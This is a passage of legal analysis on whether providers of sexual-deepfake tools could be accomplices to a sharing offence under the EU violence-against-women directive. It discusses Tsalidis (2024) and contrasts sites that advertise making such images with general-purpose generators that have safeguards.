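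The analysis does not apply directly to deepfakes of adults. Aiding requires a main offence, so in a country that punishes only sharing, a toolmaker could be an accomplice only if somebody shared the result. Tsalidis (2024), in *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, argued that providers of tools for sexual deepfakes could be aiding the sharing offence in the EU directive on violence against women, which was then a draft. The argument is convincing for sites that advertise making such images of real people, but weak for a general-purpose generator with serious safeguards, because its developers can credibly say they tried to prevent the abuse. Tsalidis also acknowledged that some EU countries do not recognise corporate criminal liability.
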